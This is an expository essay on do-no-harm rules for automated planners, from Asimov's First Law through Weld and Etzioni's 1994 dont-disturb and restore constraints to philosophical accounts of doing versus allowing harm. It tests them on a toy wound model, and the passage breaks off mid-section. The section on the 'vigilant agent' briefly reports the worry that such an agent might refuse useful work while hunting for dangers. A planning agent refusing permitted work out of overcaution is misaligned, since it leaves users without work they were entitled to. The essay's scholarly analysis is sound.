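# Do-no-harm rules for machine action plans, and the plan that heals a harm and then brings it back

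## Plans, harm and six test cases

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. Shakey's planner combined actions such as going to another place, unblocking a door or pushing an object. Freight logistics is a more recent use. For most of the field's history, researchers have wanted plans that reach the goal and, if possible, do so efficiently.

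A do-no-harm rule adds a further test, which a plan passes or fails depending on the harm it involves. Since 1994, planning researchers have proposed several such rules, inspired by the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The rules differ on cases such as a wound that was there before the robot arrived, or one that the robot caused and then dressed. The most awkward case is a robot that dresses an open wound and then tears it open again. The patient ends up where she started, but she was well for a while until the robot reopened the wound. Much the same puzzle has come up in machine learning, the theory of causation and moral philosophy.

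### The two clauses of the First Law

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), an engineer on Mercury recites the First Law while trying to work out why his robot keeps circling a pool of selenium instead of bringing some back. The law has an injury clause, "a robot may not injure a human being", and an inaction clause, which says it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey orders and the Third requires them to protect themselves, and each gives way to the laws above it.

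In a 1947 story by Asimov, the manufacturer leaves the inaction clause out of some robots built for a research station. The ordinary robots there kept rushing in to rescue people from radiation that humans can tolerate for a while but that destroys a robot almost at once. Susan Calvin, the stories' robot psychologist, points out that a robot with only the injury clause could drop a heavy weight above somebody, since it is able to catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. The clause permits the drop because the robot can still prevent the injury, and it permits the failure to catch because that is inaction, even though the two steps together kill the person.

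This is a reason to judge the whole sequence. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They argue that an action that makes things worse for a moment may be the necessary first step towards a much better end, and that a test applied to one action at a time would forbid it. A surgeon's incision is an example.

Asimov's two clauses cover doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, someone who does either is responsible for a bad outcome in the sense that they could have prevented it. Whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it is an old dispute. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, think it is no worse, and almost all their opponents think it is. The entry also warns against equating this distinction with the one between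 acting and not acting. For example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, which looks like doing harm by inaction. Asimov's wording conflates the two distinctions, since it mentions allowing harm only "through inaction".

The wording is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for planning. If a person is already bleeding when the robot arrives, one reading is that she has already come to harm, so the robot allows no new harm by walking past. Another is that she continues to come to harm until someone helps her.

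Researchers who have used the law have not always used all of it. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, quote it in full but focus mostly on active harm, while granting that "inaction can be just as dangerous". Lindner and his co-authors cite both clauses, although an earlier workshop version, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2018), links the law only to the ban on causing harm. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration that uses the inaction clause. When a person sharing a space with a robot seems to be heading for a dangerous spot, the robot's planner proposes points where the robot could block the way. The robot's makers used Asimov's laws as a trial code of ethics, "despite their obvious shortcomings".

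The original sentence is also still in use. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes prompts for AI models that contain all three laws word for word. In one prompt, the model must grade an answer as ethical, neutral or non-ethical under the laws, and in another it must comply with them when it answers. Unlike a language model, which can take the sentence as written, a planner needs harm expressed in a form it can compute.

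### What a planning task contains

The vocabulary here follows Lindner and his co-authors at the University of Freiburg. A planning task has four parts, written ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is a set of variables, each with a short list of possible values. A fact is one variable having one value, such as "door is locked", and a state is a complete assignment of values to all variables. A is the set of actions. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which change some of the facts. The starting state is s₀, and s⋆ is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that the machine can carry out in order and that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

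In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, a person stands inside a locked home without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three yes-or-no variables (inside, has keys, locked) make 2³ = 8 states, and the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. Nothing changes unless an action changes it, which is a standard assumption of classical planning.

Under that assumption, the inaction clause covers almost nothing. If the machine is the only source of change, it causes every new harm, and the only harm it can allow is harm that was there from the start. A model that covers both clauses therefore needs changes that the machine doesn't cause. Lindner and his co-authors add outside events, which they call "exogenous actions". These occur at fixed times if their preconditions hold. At each step the machine acts first, and then any event due at that time takes place.

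The machine can also choose the empty action, written ε, in which it does nothing while time passes and outside events continue. If a plan ends before the last scheduled event, the formalism pads it with empty actions until that event has occurred. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg that built a planner on this formalism, uses the same padding when comparing a plan with shortened versions of it. Otherwise, a shortened version could look harmless only because it ended before the harm occurred.

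An action can change what an event does without being able to stop it. The Freiburg paper shows this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is heading for five people and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a sidetrack where one person stands. The tram advances at times 1 and 2 whatever anybody does, but its effect is conditional on the lever's position. In one position the tram kills the five, and in the other it kills the one. The bystander can change the outcome only by pulling the lever at time 0.

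Finally, the modeller gives every fact a number for its moral value, and a fact is harmful if its number is negative. Actions get numbers too, for rules that treat some acts as bad in themselves. The value of a state is the sum of its facts' values. In the trolley model, the five people count for +5 if alive and −5 if dead, and the one person counts for +1 if alive and −1 if dead. Doing nothing therefore leads to a state worth 1 − 5 = −4, and pulling the lever leads to one worth 5 − 1 = 4.

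For rules based on consequences, the formalism evaluates only a plan's final state, so harm that appears midway and is gone by the end is not counted. To count it, a modeller has to add a fact that records it, such as "the wound was open at some point", and keep that fact true to the end.

### One wound, six plans

A model with one variable is enough to show how the rules differ. The variable, "wound", is either open or closed. The fact "wound is open" has value −1, and everything else, including the actions, has value 0. The action *treat* closes the wound and the action *cut* opens it. Neither has a precondition, so the machine can also treat a closed wound or cut an open one, which changes nothing. The empty action is always available, and in some of the plans an outside event opens the wound at time 1. The goal is blank, so every sequence of actions counts as a plan and only harm distinguishes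 one plan from another.

| Test plan | What the machine does | States of the wound | What the plan tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | ε | open, open | harm present at the start |
| Unrepaired cut | cut | closed, open | harm caused |
| Repaired cut | cut, treat | closed, open, closed | harm repaired |
| Reopened wound | treat, cut | open, closed, open | harm reintroduced |
| Unpreventable wound | ε, while an event opens the wound | closed, open | harm nobody could avoid |
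| Preventable wound | ε, while an event opens the wound | closed, open | harm allowed |

The unpreventable wound and the preventable wound both use a version of the model without *treat*, because with that action the machine could always close the wound after the event. In the preventable wound, the machine has an extra action, *shield*, and the event opens the wound only if the shield is down. If the machine had raised the shield in the first step, the wound would have stayed closed. In the unpreventable wound, there is no shield, and the wound is open at the end whatever the machine does.

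Three of the six plans have the same sequence of states. In the unrepaired cut, the unpreventable wound and the preventable wound, the wound is closed and then open. A test based only on this sequence could not distinguish a machine that cuts somebody from one that cannot prevent the wound. A rule that separates them has to depend on what opened the wound and what else the machine could have done.

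In the repaired cut, a healthy person is injured and then healed. The reopened wound contains the same two actions in the opposite order, so the person starts injured, becomes healthy and ends injured. Without the healthy state in the middle, it would match the untreated wound.

The model leaves out a great deal. A real wound that someone has torn open twice is probably worse than one left alone, and an hour without pain is worth something even if the pain comes back. In the reopened-wound case, the final wound is deliberately made exactly as bad as the first, and the healthy interval is given no value. If the second wound were deeper, almost any rule could object for that reason alone, and the case would no longer isolate the question of reintroduced harm.

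### Worse than what?

An open wound at the end has value −1, but to tell whether the machine did harm, we have to compare the plan's result with another state of affairs, usually called a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes this idea explicit for machines that learn by reward. It splits the problem into two choices, which baseline to use and how to measure the distance from it. The toy model has only one wound and two values, so there is hardly any distance to measure, and the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

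The simplest candidate is the starting state. Weld and Etzioni use the world at the moment of the command as a "reference point", so a machine need not clean up a mess that was already there.

Another possible baseline is what would have happened had the machine done nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can be defined in more than one way, for instance as a machine that nobody ever switched on, or as one that takes the empty action at every step. In a world without outside events, doing nothing preserves the starting state, so this baseline is the same as the starting state. The two differ in the unpreventable wound, where the wound starts out closed but would have been open at the end even if the machine had never moved.

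A third baseline is the same plan with some or all of its actions left out. Lindner and colleagues replace the omitted actions with empty ones and run the plan again, skipping any later action that has become impossible as a result. Leaving out every action gives the do-nothing baseline, so this comparison includes that one.

The widest comparison is with the best result the machine could have achieved by any available course of action, including steps outside its plan. In the case of the untreated wound, the machine did nothing, so its plan has no actions to leave out and every shortened version also ends with an open wound. The widest comparison also includes the option of treating the wound, which would have closed it.

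For the reopened wound the results are quick to work out. The wound was open at the start, and it would have stayed open if the machine had done nothing. Leaving actions out gives four versions of the plan, counting the original:

- *treat*, *cut*: the wound ends open
- ε, *cut*: the wound ends open
- ε, ε: the wound ends open
- *treat*, ε: the wound ends closed

Only the version that keeps the treatment and drops the cut does better than the original. No plan could do better than this version, since no state is worth more than 0.

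| Baseline | Wound under the baseline | Reopened wound by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | open | no worse |
| Doing nothing throughout | open | no worse |
| Same plan with the cut left out | closed | worse by 1 |
| Best the machine could have done | closed | worse by 1 |

Lindner and colleagues describe such a plan and see reasons for both answers. They note that nothing is lost compared with the initial situation, yet the plan passes through a state from which the next action leads to harm. Right after the treatment, the patient's wound is closed and the machine is about to cut her, so from that point on the plan is the same as the unrepaired cut. But someone who saw the patient only before the machine arrived and after it left could not tell the plan from the untreated wound.

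## Asimov's First Law as a rule for planners, 1942 to 1994

Asimov's three laws first appeared together in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, as Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues note in *Asimovian Multiagents*. The story was *Runaround*, and its plot depends on how the laws rank. The robot circles the selenium pool because its orders send it toward the pool and self-protection drives it back. According to The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, the engineers end the deadlock by putting themselves in danger and telling the robot that they will die without the selenium. The First Law then applies, and the conflict between the other two no longer matters.

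Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined the laws' implications for information technology. A year later, Weld and Etzioni turned part of the First Law into constraints that a planner can check. They start from two mishaps. In one, a construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape. Both agents achieve their goals, but the goals cover only the pothole and the disk use.

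Weld and Etzioni decided against an obvious remedy, a utility function that ranks states of the world from better to worse, because it would take too much computation. An agent with a utility function must, in the worst case, examine every plan to find the best one. They wanted instead an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint. Proving in a general logic of time that each action is harmless would also take too much computation. Agents that react to their surroundings without planning would need careful engineering for every goal, and again for every user with a different idea of harm.

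To keep the problem manageable, Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the starting state completely, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. The description of each action must also list every fact the action changes, so a planner can't detect a harm that the modeller forgot to list. They don't claim that theirs is the right way to formalise the law, and they close with a long list of open questions.

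### Dont-disturb and restore

The stricter of their two rules, dont-disturb, is for conditions that the agent should never break. Call the starting state W₀, the actions A₁ to Aₙ, and the state after the j-th action Wⱼ. C is the protected condition, for example "file f is on tape", and θ fills in the blanks, so that Cθ might be "paper.tex is on tape". The symbol ⊨ means that the condition holds in that state. A sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

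if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Whatever was true at the start must be true after every step. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every order it allows must meet this condition.

The weaker rule, restore, is for tidiness, such as hanging up phones, closing drawers and recompressing files. It applies only to the final state Wₙ, and it makes an exception for the goal, G. A plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

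if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

So whatever was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

Dont-disturb always ranks above the user's goals, and the goals always rank above restore. If the only way to free disk space is to delete valuable files, the agent must refuse. If the only way to carry out a command leaves one file uncompressed, the agent should go ahead, because Weld and Etzioni assume that a direct order matters more to the user than a general wish for tidiness.

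The formula for restore doesn't fully produce this ranking. It allows a plan to leave a condition unrestored only if the goal logically requires that condition to be false. Suppose the goal is to find a message, and the only way to find it leaves a file uncompressed. Finding a message doesn't logically require an uncompressed file, so the plan violates restore as written. The agent still carries out the plan, because the planning algorithm drops clean-up goals it can't meet. The ranking therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the definition.

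### The world as the agent found it

Both formulas begin with "if W₀ ⊨ Cθ", so they do not protect a condition that was already false when the command arrived. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a user, Gore, who wants all of his files protected from other readers. If one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable but must not expose any more files.

Dont-disturb constraints also have a technical advantage in that any set of them is consistent. Each one protects only what was true at the start, and all of those things were true together, so an agent that changes nothing satisfies every constraint. If one user protects "the wound is closed" and another protects "the wound is open", only one of the two conditions holds at the start, so only that constraint restricts the agent. Constraints that demand that certain conditions hold, whatever was true at the start, can contradict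 one another, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a set of them is consistent. The same reasoning shows that any set of restore constraints is consistent.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate the point with dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they say forbids the agent to change whether P is true of anything. Under their own formula, this constraint has no effect. P is never both true and false of x at the start, so the "if" part always fails and every plan passes. To keep P from changing, the user needs two constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)). For the wound, that pair would also forbid the agent to treat a patient who is already bleeding.

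### The six plans under the two rules

If C is "the wound is closed", the untreated wound passes both rules, because C is false at the start and neither rule applies. The unrepaired cut fails both, because C is true at the start and false at the end. The repaired cut fails dont-disturb, because the wound is open after the first step, but passes restore, because it is closed again at the end. Dont-disturb would therefore prohibit a surgeon from making any incision, even one she later stitched up.

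In the reopened-wound example, the wound is open at the start. The "if" part of both formulas is therefore false, and the plan satisfies them however many times the machine treats the patient and cuts her again. But Weld and Etzioni introduce dont-disturb by writing that a plan satisfies the constraint "if none of the actions make C false". The plan fails this test because the treatment closes the wound and the cut then makes "the wound is closed" false.

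A few lines later they describe the rule again, as a ban on "creating any additional violations of C". This wording could be read as either forbidding or allowing the cut, which adds a violation compared with the state just before it, when there was none, but not compared with the starting state.

The theory does not cover the two test plans with an outside event, the unpreventable wound and the preventable wound, because Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent causes change. The formulas can still be applied if W₁ is the state after both the empty action and the event. The wound is then closed in W₀ and open in W₁, so both plans fail both rules. However, both plans satisfy the sentence about actions, because the event opened the wound, not an action.

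| Test plan | Dont-disturb, by the formula | Dont-disturb, by the sentence about actions | Restore, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | passes | passes | passes |
| Unrepaired cut | fails | fails | fails |
| Repaired cut | fails | fails | passes |
| Reopened wound | passes | fails | passes |
| Unpreventable wound | fails | passes | fails |
| Preventable wound | fails | passes | fails |

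The formula and the sentence agree on only three of the six plans. They disagree only on the reopened wound if nothing but the agent acts. When outside events can also occur, the formula counts a wound as a violation even if the machine could do nothing about it. Consistency is then no longer guaranteed, because every course of action, including doing nothing, violates the constraint when a wound is unpreventable.

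In the preventable wound case, the formula would require the machine to raise the shield. This requirement resembles Asimov's inaction clause, but it is accidental and covers only part of the clause. The machine would have to protect a healthy person from a coming injury, but it could still walk past someone who was already bleeding when it arrived.

The verdict on the reopened wound also depends on how the user divides the work into commands, because each new command resets the reference point. If one command leads to a plan that treats the patient and then cuts her, the plan passes. If separate commands lead to the treatment and the cut, the wound is already closed when the second command arrives, so the cut fails. The reset can also reduce what the agent has to do. A file it left uncompressed after yesterday's job is part of today's starting state, so the agent has no duty to compress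 it.

### Four answers to a threat

Weld and Etzioni build dont-disturb into the planner as a check on each action it considers adding. For each effect of the action, a function called *violation* returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the function returns "Q is false". If the effect can't break the constraint, it returns "false" and the planner continues. Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The search for a plan may still become much longer, or never end, if safe plans are hard to find.

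In the disk example, the constraint requires everything to be either on tape or still a file on the disk. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which would make "paper.tex is a file" false. The function returns "paper.tex is not on tape", and the planner can respond in four ways.

It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. That doesn't work here, because paper.tex existed at the start.

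If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner can *confront* the threat by ensuring that the condition is false when the action takes place. For example, a command might empty a cache and delete the paper only if it is in the cache folder. The planner could then move the paper out first. But the plain delete command always deletes, so confrontation doesn't work here either.

To *evade* the threat, the planner makes the rest of the constraint true, so that the effect does no damage. Here it adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape before the deletion.

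Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free the space. It must therefore either archive paper.tex before deleting it or not delete it.

Disavowal allows the planner to add the cut that reopens the wound, because the cut's effect, "the wound is open", was true at the start. The algorithm therefore matches the formula but not the sentence about actions.

That choice has a practical reason. Suppose the softbot creates a temporary file in the middle of a job and deletes it afterwards. At the start the file is on neither disk nor tape, so the constraint is false for it. Creating the file makes the constraint true, and deleting it makes the constraint false again, the same pattern as the reopened wound. If no action could ever make the constraint false, the softbot would have to archive all its scratch files before deleting them. With the formula and the disavow step,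 it can delete them without archiving them first.

Discarding a scratch file is very different from discarding a patient, but the formula treats them alike. Protecting a different condition in the one-wound model doesn't help either. Dont-disturb("the wound is open") would reject the plan, but only because it forbids the treatment. No constraint on that one variable both permits the treatment and forbids the cut that follows.

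To rule out a plan that closes a wound and then reopens it, a modeller can add a fact that becomes true once the wound has been closed and then stays true. The protected condition is then "either the wound has never been closed, or it is closed now". This condition is true at the start of the plan and false at the end, so the plan fails both rules. Under restore, the untreated wound and the repaired cut still pass, and the unrepaired cut still fails. The modeller has to decide which conditions need such a fact, because adding one for every file would bring back the problem with scratch files.

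This repair would fail because the disavow step tests whether the *effect* was true at the start, while the formula tests whether the *protected condition* was. The two tests agree for a simple condition, but they can give different results when the constraint contains an "or". Suppose a document is on tape at the start but not on the disk. The softbot copies it to the disk, erases the tape and then deletes the copy. When it erases the tape, the disk copy keeps the constraint true, so the planner can evade the threat. When it deletes the copy, the planner disavows the threat because the effect "not a file on the disk" was true at the start. The planner therefore accepts every step, even though the document is lost. In the same way, it would allow the cut even with the added memory, since the wound was open at the start. The planner should disavow a threat only if the protected condition was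 false at the start, which is the test that Weld and Etzioni use in their algorithm for tidiness.

### Cleaning up afterwards

In the first phase of that algorithm, the planner finds a safe plan for the user's goal and ignores tidiness. In the second, it uses the *violation* function to check each effect in the plan against each restore constraint. When an effect breaks a condition, the planner adds that condition as a new goal only if it was true at the start. An effect that covers many objects, such as uncompressing a whole folder, produces one clean-up goal for each object whose condition held at the start. The planner then tries to extend the plan to meet the new goals. If it runs out of ways to meet one, it drops that goal and tries the next.

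For the repaired cut, the planner might choose the cut in the first phase because it serves a medical goal, and would add the treatment in the second. It would add nothing in the second phase for the reopened wound.

Cleaning can make a new mess. When the agent wipes the kitchen counter, for example, crumbs may fall on a clean floor. The planner therefore has to run the same check on every action it adds in the second phase, and it may add a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

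The algorithm can also miss a tidy plan that exists, because the first phase selects actions without regard to the mess they leave. Suppose a medical robot can reach a diagnosis by either cutting the patient or scanning her, and it has no way to close a wound. If the first phase selects the cut, the second tries to close the wound, fails and gives up, even though a scan would have left no wound. The planner could revisit the first phase whenever a clean-up goal fails, but then it might have to search through every way of reaching the original goal.

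Weld and Etzioni report that the problem didn't arise in any case they investigated. A softbot searching compressed mail files could easily compress them again afterwards. They think this is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. They also conjecture that an agent can usually pursue its clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals. But an injury can't be undone the way a file can be recompressed, so success with mail files is weak evidence about the harms Asimov had in mind.

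Some tasks also necessarily use things up in ways no later step can undo, as making an omelette uses up eggs. For such cases Weld and Etzioni suggest a third kind of constraint, *min-consume*, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan, which was their objection to utility functions.

### The vigilant agent

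Dont-disturb and restore cover the agent's own actions. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a human from harming herself, and they see a primitive form of vigilance in a computer prompt to confirm that you really want to delete all your files.

They sketch an extension that gives each constraint an extra slot naming whose conduct it covers. With "self" in the slot, the rules work as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to stop him from breaking the safety constraints. With "everyone", it would do this for all other agents. The sketch gives no formula for the extended rules, so it is unclear whether an agent that cleans up after everyone would have to treat a wound that was there before the command. Even "everyone" covers only agents, so the extended rules would not cover harm from a falling rock.

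Weld and Etzioni themselves doubted that the idea would work. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so its tidying might undo something they want. It also can't reliably tell when a person has finished, so it might start clearing up while she is still working. They expected users to find vigilance "extremely annoying". They worried most that an agent with incomplete knowledge of the world might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

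This last problem also arises outside their notation. A duty to prevent harm has no natural limit, whereas a duty not to cause harm ends when the agent stops acting. The six test plans avoid the problem because the machine knows in advance whether the event will happen and whether a shield is available.

### What later planners did with the rules

The 1994 constraints soon became part of a shared language for planning tasks. *PDDL*, the manual for the Planning Domain Definition Language (Ghallab, Knoblock and colleagues, 1998), which Weld co-wrote, includes "safety constraints" and refers readers to the 1994 paper for details. The manual repeats the example of files on tape, which Weld and Etzioni had used for dont-disturb, but requires the constraint to hold only at the end of the plan, as restore does. A softbot could therefore delete the only copy of a file if it could bring the file back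 before finishing.

The manual allows a plan only if every safety constraint is true at the end, but it adds that the agent need not make a constraint true, only avoid new violations. These rules conflict when a plan leaves an existing wound untreated, because the first forbids the plan and the second allows it. A plan that heals the wound and then reopens it fails the first rule, but it is still unclear, as it was in 1994, whether the reopening counts as a "new" violation.

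Few planners seem to have used PDDL's safety constraints. Green and Dolejsi, in *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, an online guide to the language, rate support for them as "Poor/None" and their use as "Rare/None". They describe a safety constraint as something that must be true at the end of a plan, and say its difference from a goal "is not really clear". On that description there is hardly any difference, but the guide leaves out the exemption for conditions that were already false at the start, which set the 1994 rules apart.

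Other researchers kept the aim of safe behaviour but used different tests. Gordon, in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), studied agents that change their plans by learning, and used formal verification to make sure the plans satisfied critical constraints. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), developed ways to find plans in which a given condition is never true. This rule is absolute and does not compare the plan's states with any reference point. If the condition to avoid is "the wound is open", and the starting state counts as part of the plan, then no plan is acceptable for a patient who is already bleeding, not even one that treats her at once.

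The 1994 work did not become a shared starting point for later research. In 2019 Lindner and colleagues started instead from machine ethics, and extended principles for judging single actions to whole plans. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues write that incomplete goals appear to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature", and they don't cite Weld and Etzioni. But one of their own proposals resembles restore, which is to find a plan that reaches the goal with as few side effects as possible. They count as a side effect any fact that differs between the starting state and the final state although the goal did not require the change. Comparing against the starting state has caused trouble for learning agents, which work in worlds that change by themselves. Klassen and colleagues point out that this trouble is less visible under the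 assumptions of classical planning.

Their experiments show that the number of changed facts can be a poor measure of harm. In one, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and two animals can't cross the oil. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and cut the animals off from all three places they might want to reach. The plan with the fewest side effects caused 13, took about forty times as long to find, and still cut them off from all three. A plan chosen to keep those places reachable blocked only one of them.

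Restore at least lets the modeller protect "the wound is closed" without protecting "the wound is open", whereas the count of side effects treats the two alike. If a patient is bleeding at the start and no goal is set, treating her and leaving her well counts as one side effect. Treating her and then cutting her open again counts as none, so the plan that reopens the wound ranks higher.

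## Whether taking back one's own help is a harm, from 1984 onwards

A rule that compares only the start and end of a plan permits a machine to heal a wound and then reopen it. It would also permit what a passer-by does in the following case. A fallen beam has trapped a woman by the legs. The passer-by lifts the beam off and lays it on the floor beside her. Before she can crawl away, he picks up a wrench that had been under the beam, puts the beam back across her legs and leaves. She is now as trapped, and in as much pain, as if nobody had come.

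Most people would probably say that the man did something terrible to the woman by putting the beam back on her, and something worse than if he had looked in and walked on. The second claim is harder to defend, since his visit as a whole left her no worse off and even gave her a moment's relief. Consequentialists can easily explain why he should have left the beam on the floor, which would have taken him no effort and spared her a great deal of suffering. But if the beam was easy to lift, they would say much the same about a man who saw her and did nothing. To show that putting the beam back is worse than never lifting it, we need to explain why putting a beam on someone differs from leaving it there.

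Philosophers have written a good deal about a related problem, in which someone who is keeping another person alive stops doing so. Most of them agree about the case of the beam, but they disagree about cases involving respirators and safety nets.

### Starting a harm and letting one run

Foot (1984), in *Killing and Letting Die*, argued that what matters is how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to a death. Someone who starts the sequence or keeps it going is the "agent" of the death, and someone who only lets it run is not. In her example, we are driving to save five people from the incoming tide. We may leave another man to die elsewhere if we have no time to save him as well, but we may not drive over a man trapped on the road ahead to reach the five. One man dies and five live in either case. Foot explains the difference by rights, since it usually takes more to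 justify interfering with someone than withholding help.

Foot says that turning off a respirator seems morally no different from allowing the patient to die, even though people might call it killing. The illness was already under way and the machine was holding it back. She calls removing such a barrier "enabling" and counts it as a way of allowing harm.

Suppose the passer-by had held the beam up in his arms for a minute and then let it down. The weight was bearing down the whole time and he stopped resisting it, so on Foot's account he let the original sequence continue. But once the beam is lying on the floor, it no longer threatens the woman, and putting it back on her legs starts a new sequence, even though the result is the same. Even if this only resumed the old sequence, Foot would still count him as the agent of the harm, because he would be keeping a sequence going that would otherwise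 have stopped.

### Whose help it was, and whether it was finished

The cases in McMahan (1993), *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, suggest that removing a barrier can sometimes be more than allowing the harm behind it. Most readers take Foot to mean that it is always merely allowing. In one case, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets her die if he moves it to catch other people.

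*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, by Woollard, summarises Jeff McMahan's conditions for removing a barrier to harm. Someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if and only if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet started to work. A firefighter who takes his net away before a falling jumper reaches it meets these conditions, even though the net stands up without him. An enemy who takes the same net away does not, because he didn't provide it.

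The enemy is malicious and the firefighter isn't, which may colour our judgment, so Woollard gives both the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks he allows the jumper's death and acts permissibly if he takes back his own net, but does harm and acts wrongly if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper. She admits that many people would call it murder if he took back his own net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. Her explanation is that withdrawing help is an action, and that whether someone acted can matter morally even when he only allowed the harm.

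In the beam case the passer-by supplied all the help himself, so the verdict depends on whether that help was finished. In a variant of the story, he raises the beam with the jack from his car, takes the wrench, lowers the jack and drives off with it. The woman ends up trapped in both versions. Under McMahan's conditions, he allows harm when he takes the jack, because the help still relied on his equipment. He does harm when he puts the beam back in the original story, because once the beam was on the floor, she would have stayed free without any more help from him.

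But the jack needs no further effort either. McMahan treats such help as still in progress if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider". Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that this covertly relies on a moral judgment. The distinction between killing and letting die is supposed to help explain why some conduct is permissible, and the explanation is circular if the distinction itself depends on what a person has a right to take. They propose a test that doesn't refer to rights, under which you let something happen only if it would have happened had you made no decision. Under this test, the man who removes the jack causes the harm, because the beam would otherwise have stayed up.

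The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out another awkward result of the ownership condition. A man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, McMahan's conditions may imply that this person merely allows the man to hang.

Quinn's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, asks whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action, and so counts the removal of a barrier as doing harm. Another test asks whether the harm would have happened if the person had never existed. Kagan discussed that one and dismissed it. Applied to the two beam stories, the accounts give these answers:

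| Account | Takes his own jack away | Puts the beam back |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | allows harm | does harm |
| McMahan | allows harm | does harm |
| Quinn | does harm | does harm |
| Persson and Savulescu | does harm | does harm |
| "If he had never existed" | allows harm | allows harm |

### Help that needs nothing more

Only the last test excuses the passer-by for putting the beam back, and it has serious problems. Suppose the firefighter catches the jumper in his net, carries her back up to the roof and throws her off. Without him she would have died in her first fall, so by this test he merely allowed her death. Howard-Snyder has a less fanciful counterexample. An SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death has killed the prisoner, even though a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home with a sore throat.

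The test gives opposite answers depending on when we imagine the man gone. If he had never come, the woman would have been trapped, but if he had fainted just after laying the beam on the floor, she would have been free. The same choice arises in planning, where we can compare a plan with doing nothing throughout or with the same plan without the cut.

Rickless treats removing a barrier as allowing harm, but even he makes an exception for the gallows, because nothing threatens the man until someone pulls the lever. By the same reasoning, he should say that the passer-by does harm, since nothing threatens the woman once the beam is on the floor. Hanser puts removed barriers in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He thinks this is morally equivalent to letting people die, unless the resources they need belong to someone else. But the woman has already been saved, so his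 category doesn't seem to cover her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks it matters whether the help is finished because people have a stronger claim against someone to what they have independently of that person's current efforts. A patient whose doctor stops running her respirator loses only what the doctor was still giving her, whereas a patient whose wound has closed needs nothing more from whoever closed it. She does owe the closed wound to that person's past efforts, but if past efforts gave people the right to take back their help, a surgeon who once saved a man's life would be entitled to kill him ten years later.

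If help is finished once it needs no further effort, the planning model can test for this by having the machine take the empty action after the treatment and checking whether the wound stays closed. In the reopened-wound plan it stays closed, so the later cut undoes completed help. If the wound reopened whenever the machine stopped pressing on it, stopping would withdraw help still in progress. The model cannot represent who owns a dressing, so it can't capture the part of McMahan's account that concerns property.

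It also treats cutting a patient and pulling off her dressing as the same change, since each makes "wound is open" true. Cutting her is much closer to an ordinary injury. The philosophers' hardest cases are mostly like pulling off the dressing, where someone removes an obstacle and an existing threat then causes the harm.

### The whole visit or the last act

The argument so far covers only the moment when the passer-by puts the beam back. He could object that this unfairly ignores the good he did a minute earlier. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) defends a rule for judging a person's conduct as a whole, and his examples very closely resemble the reopened wound.

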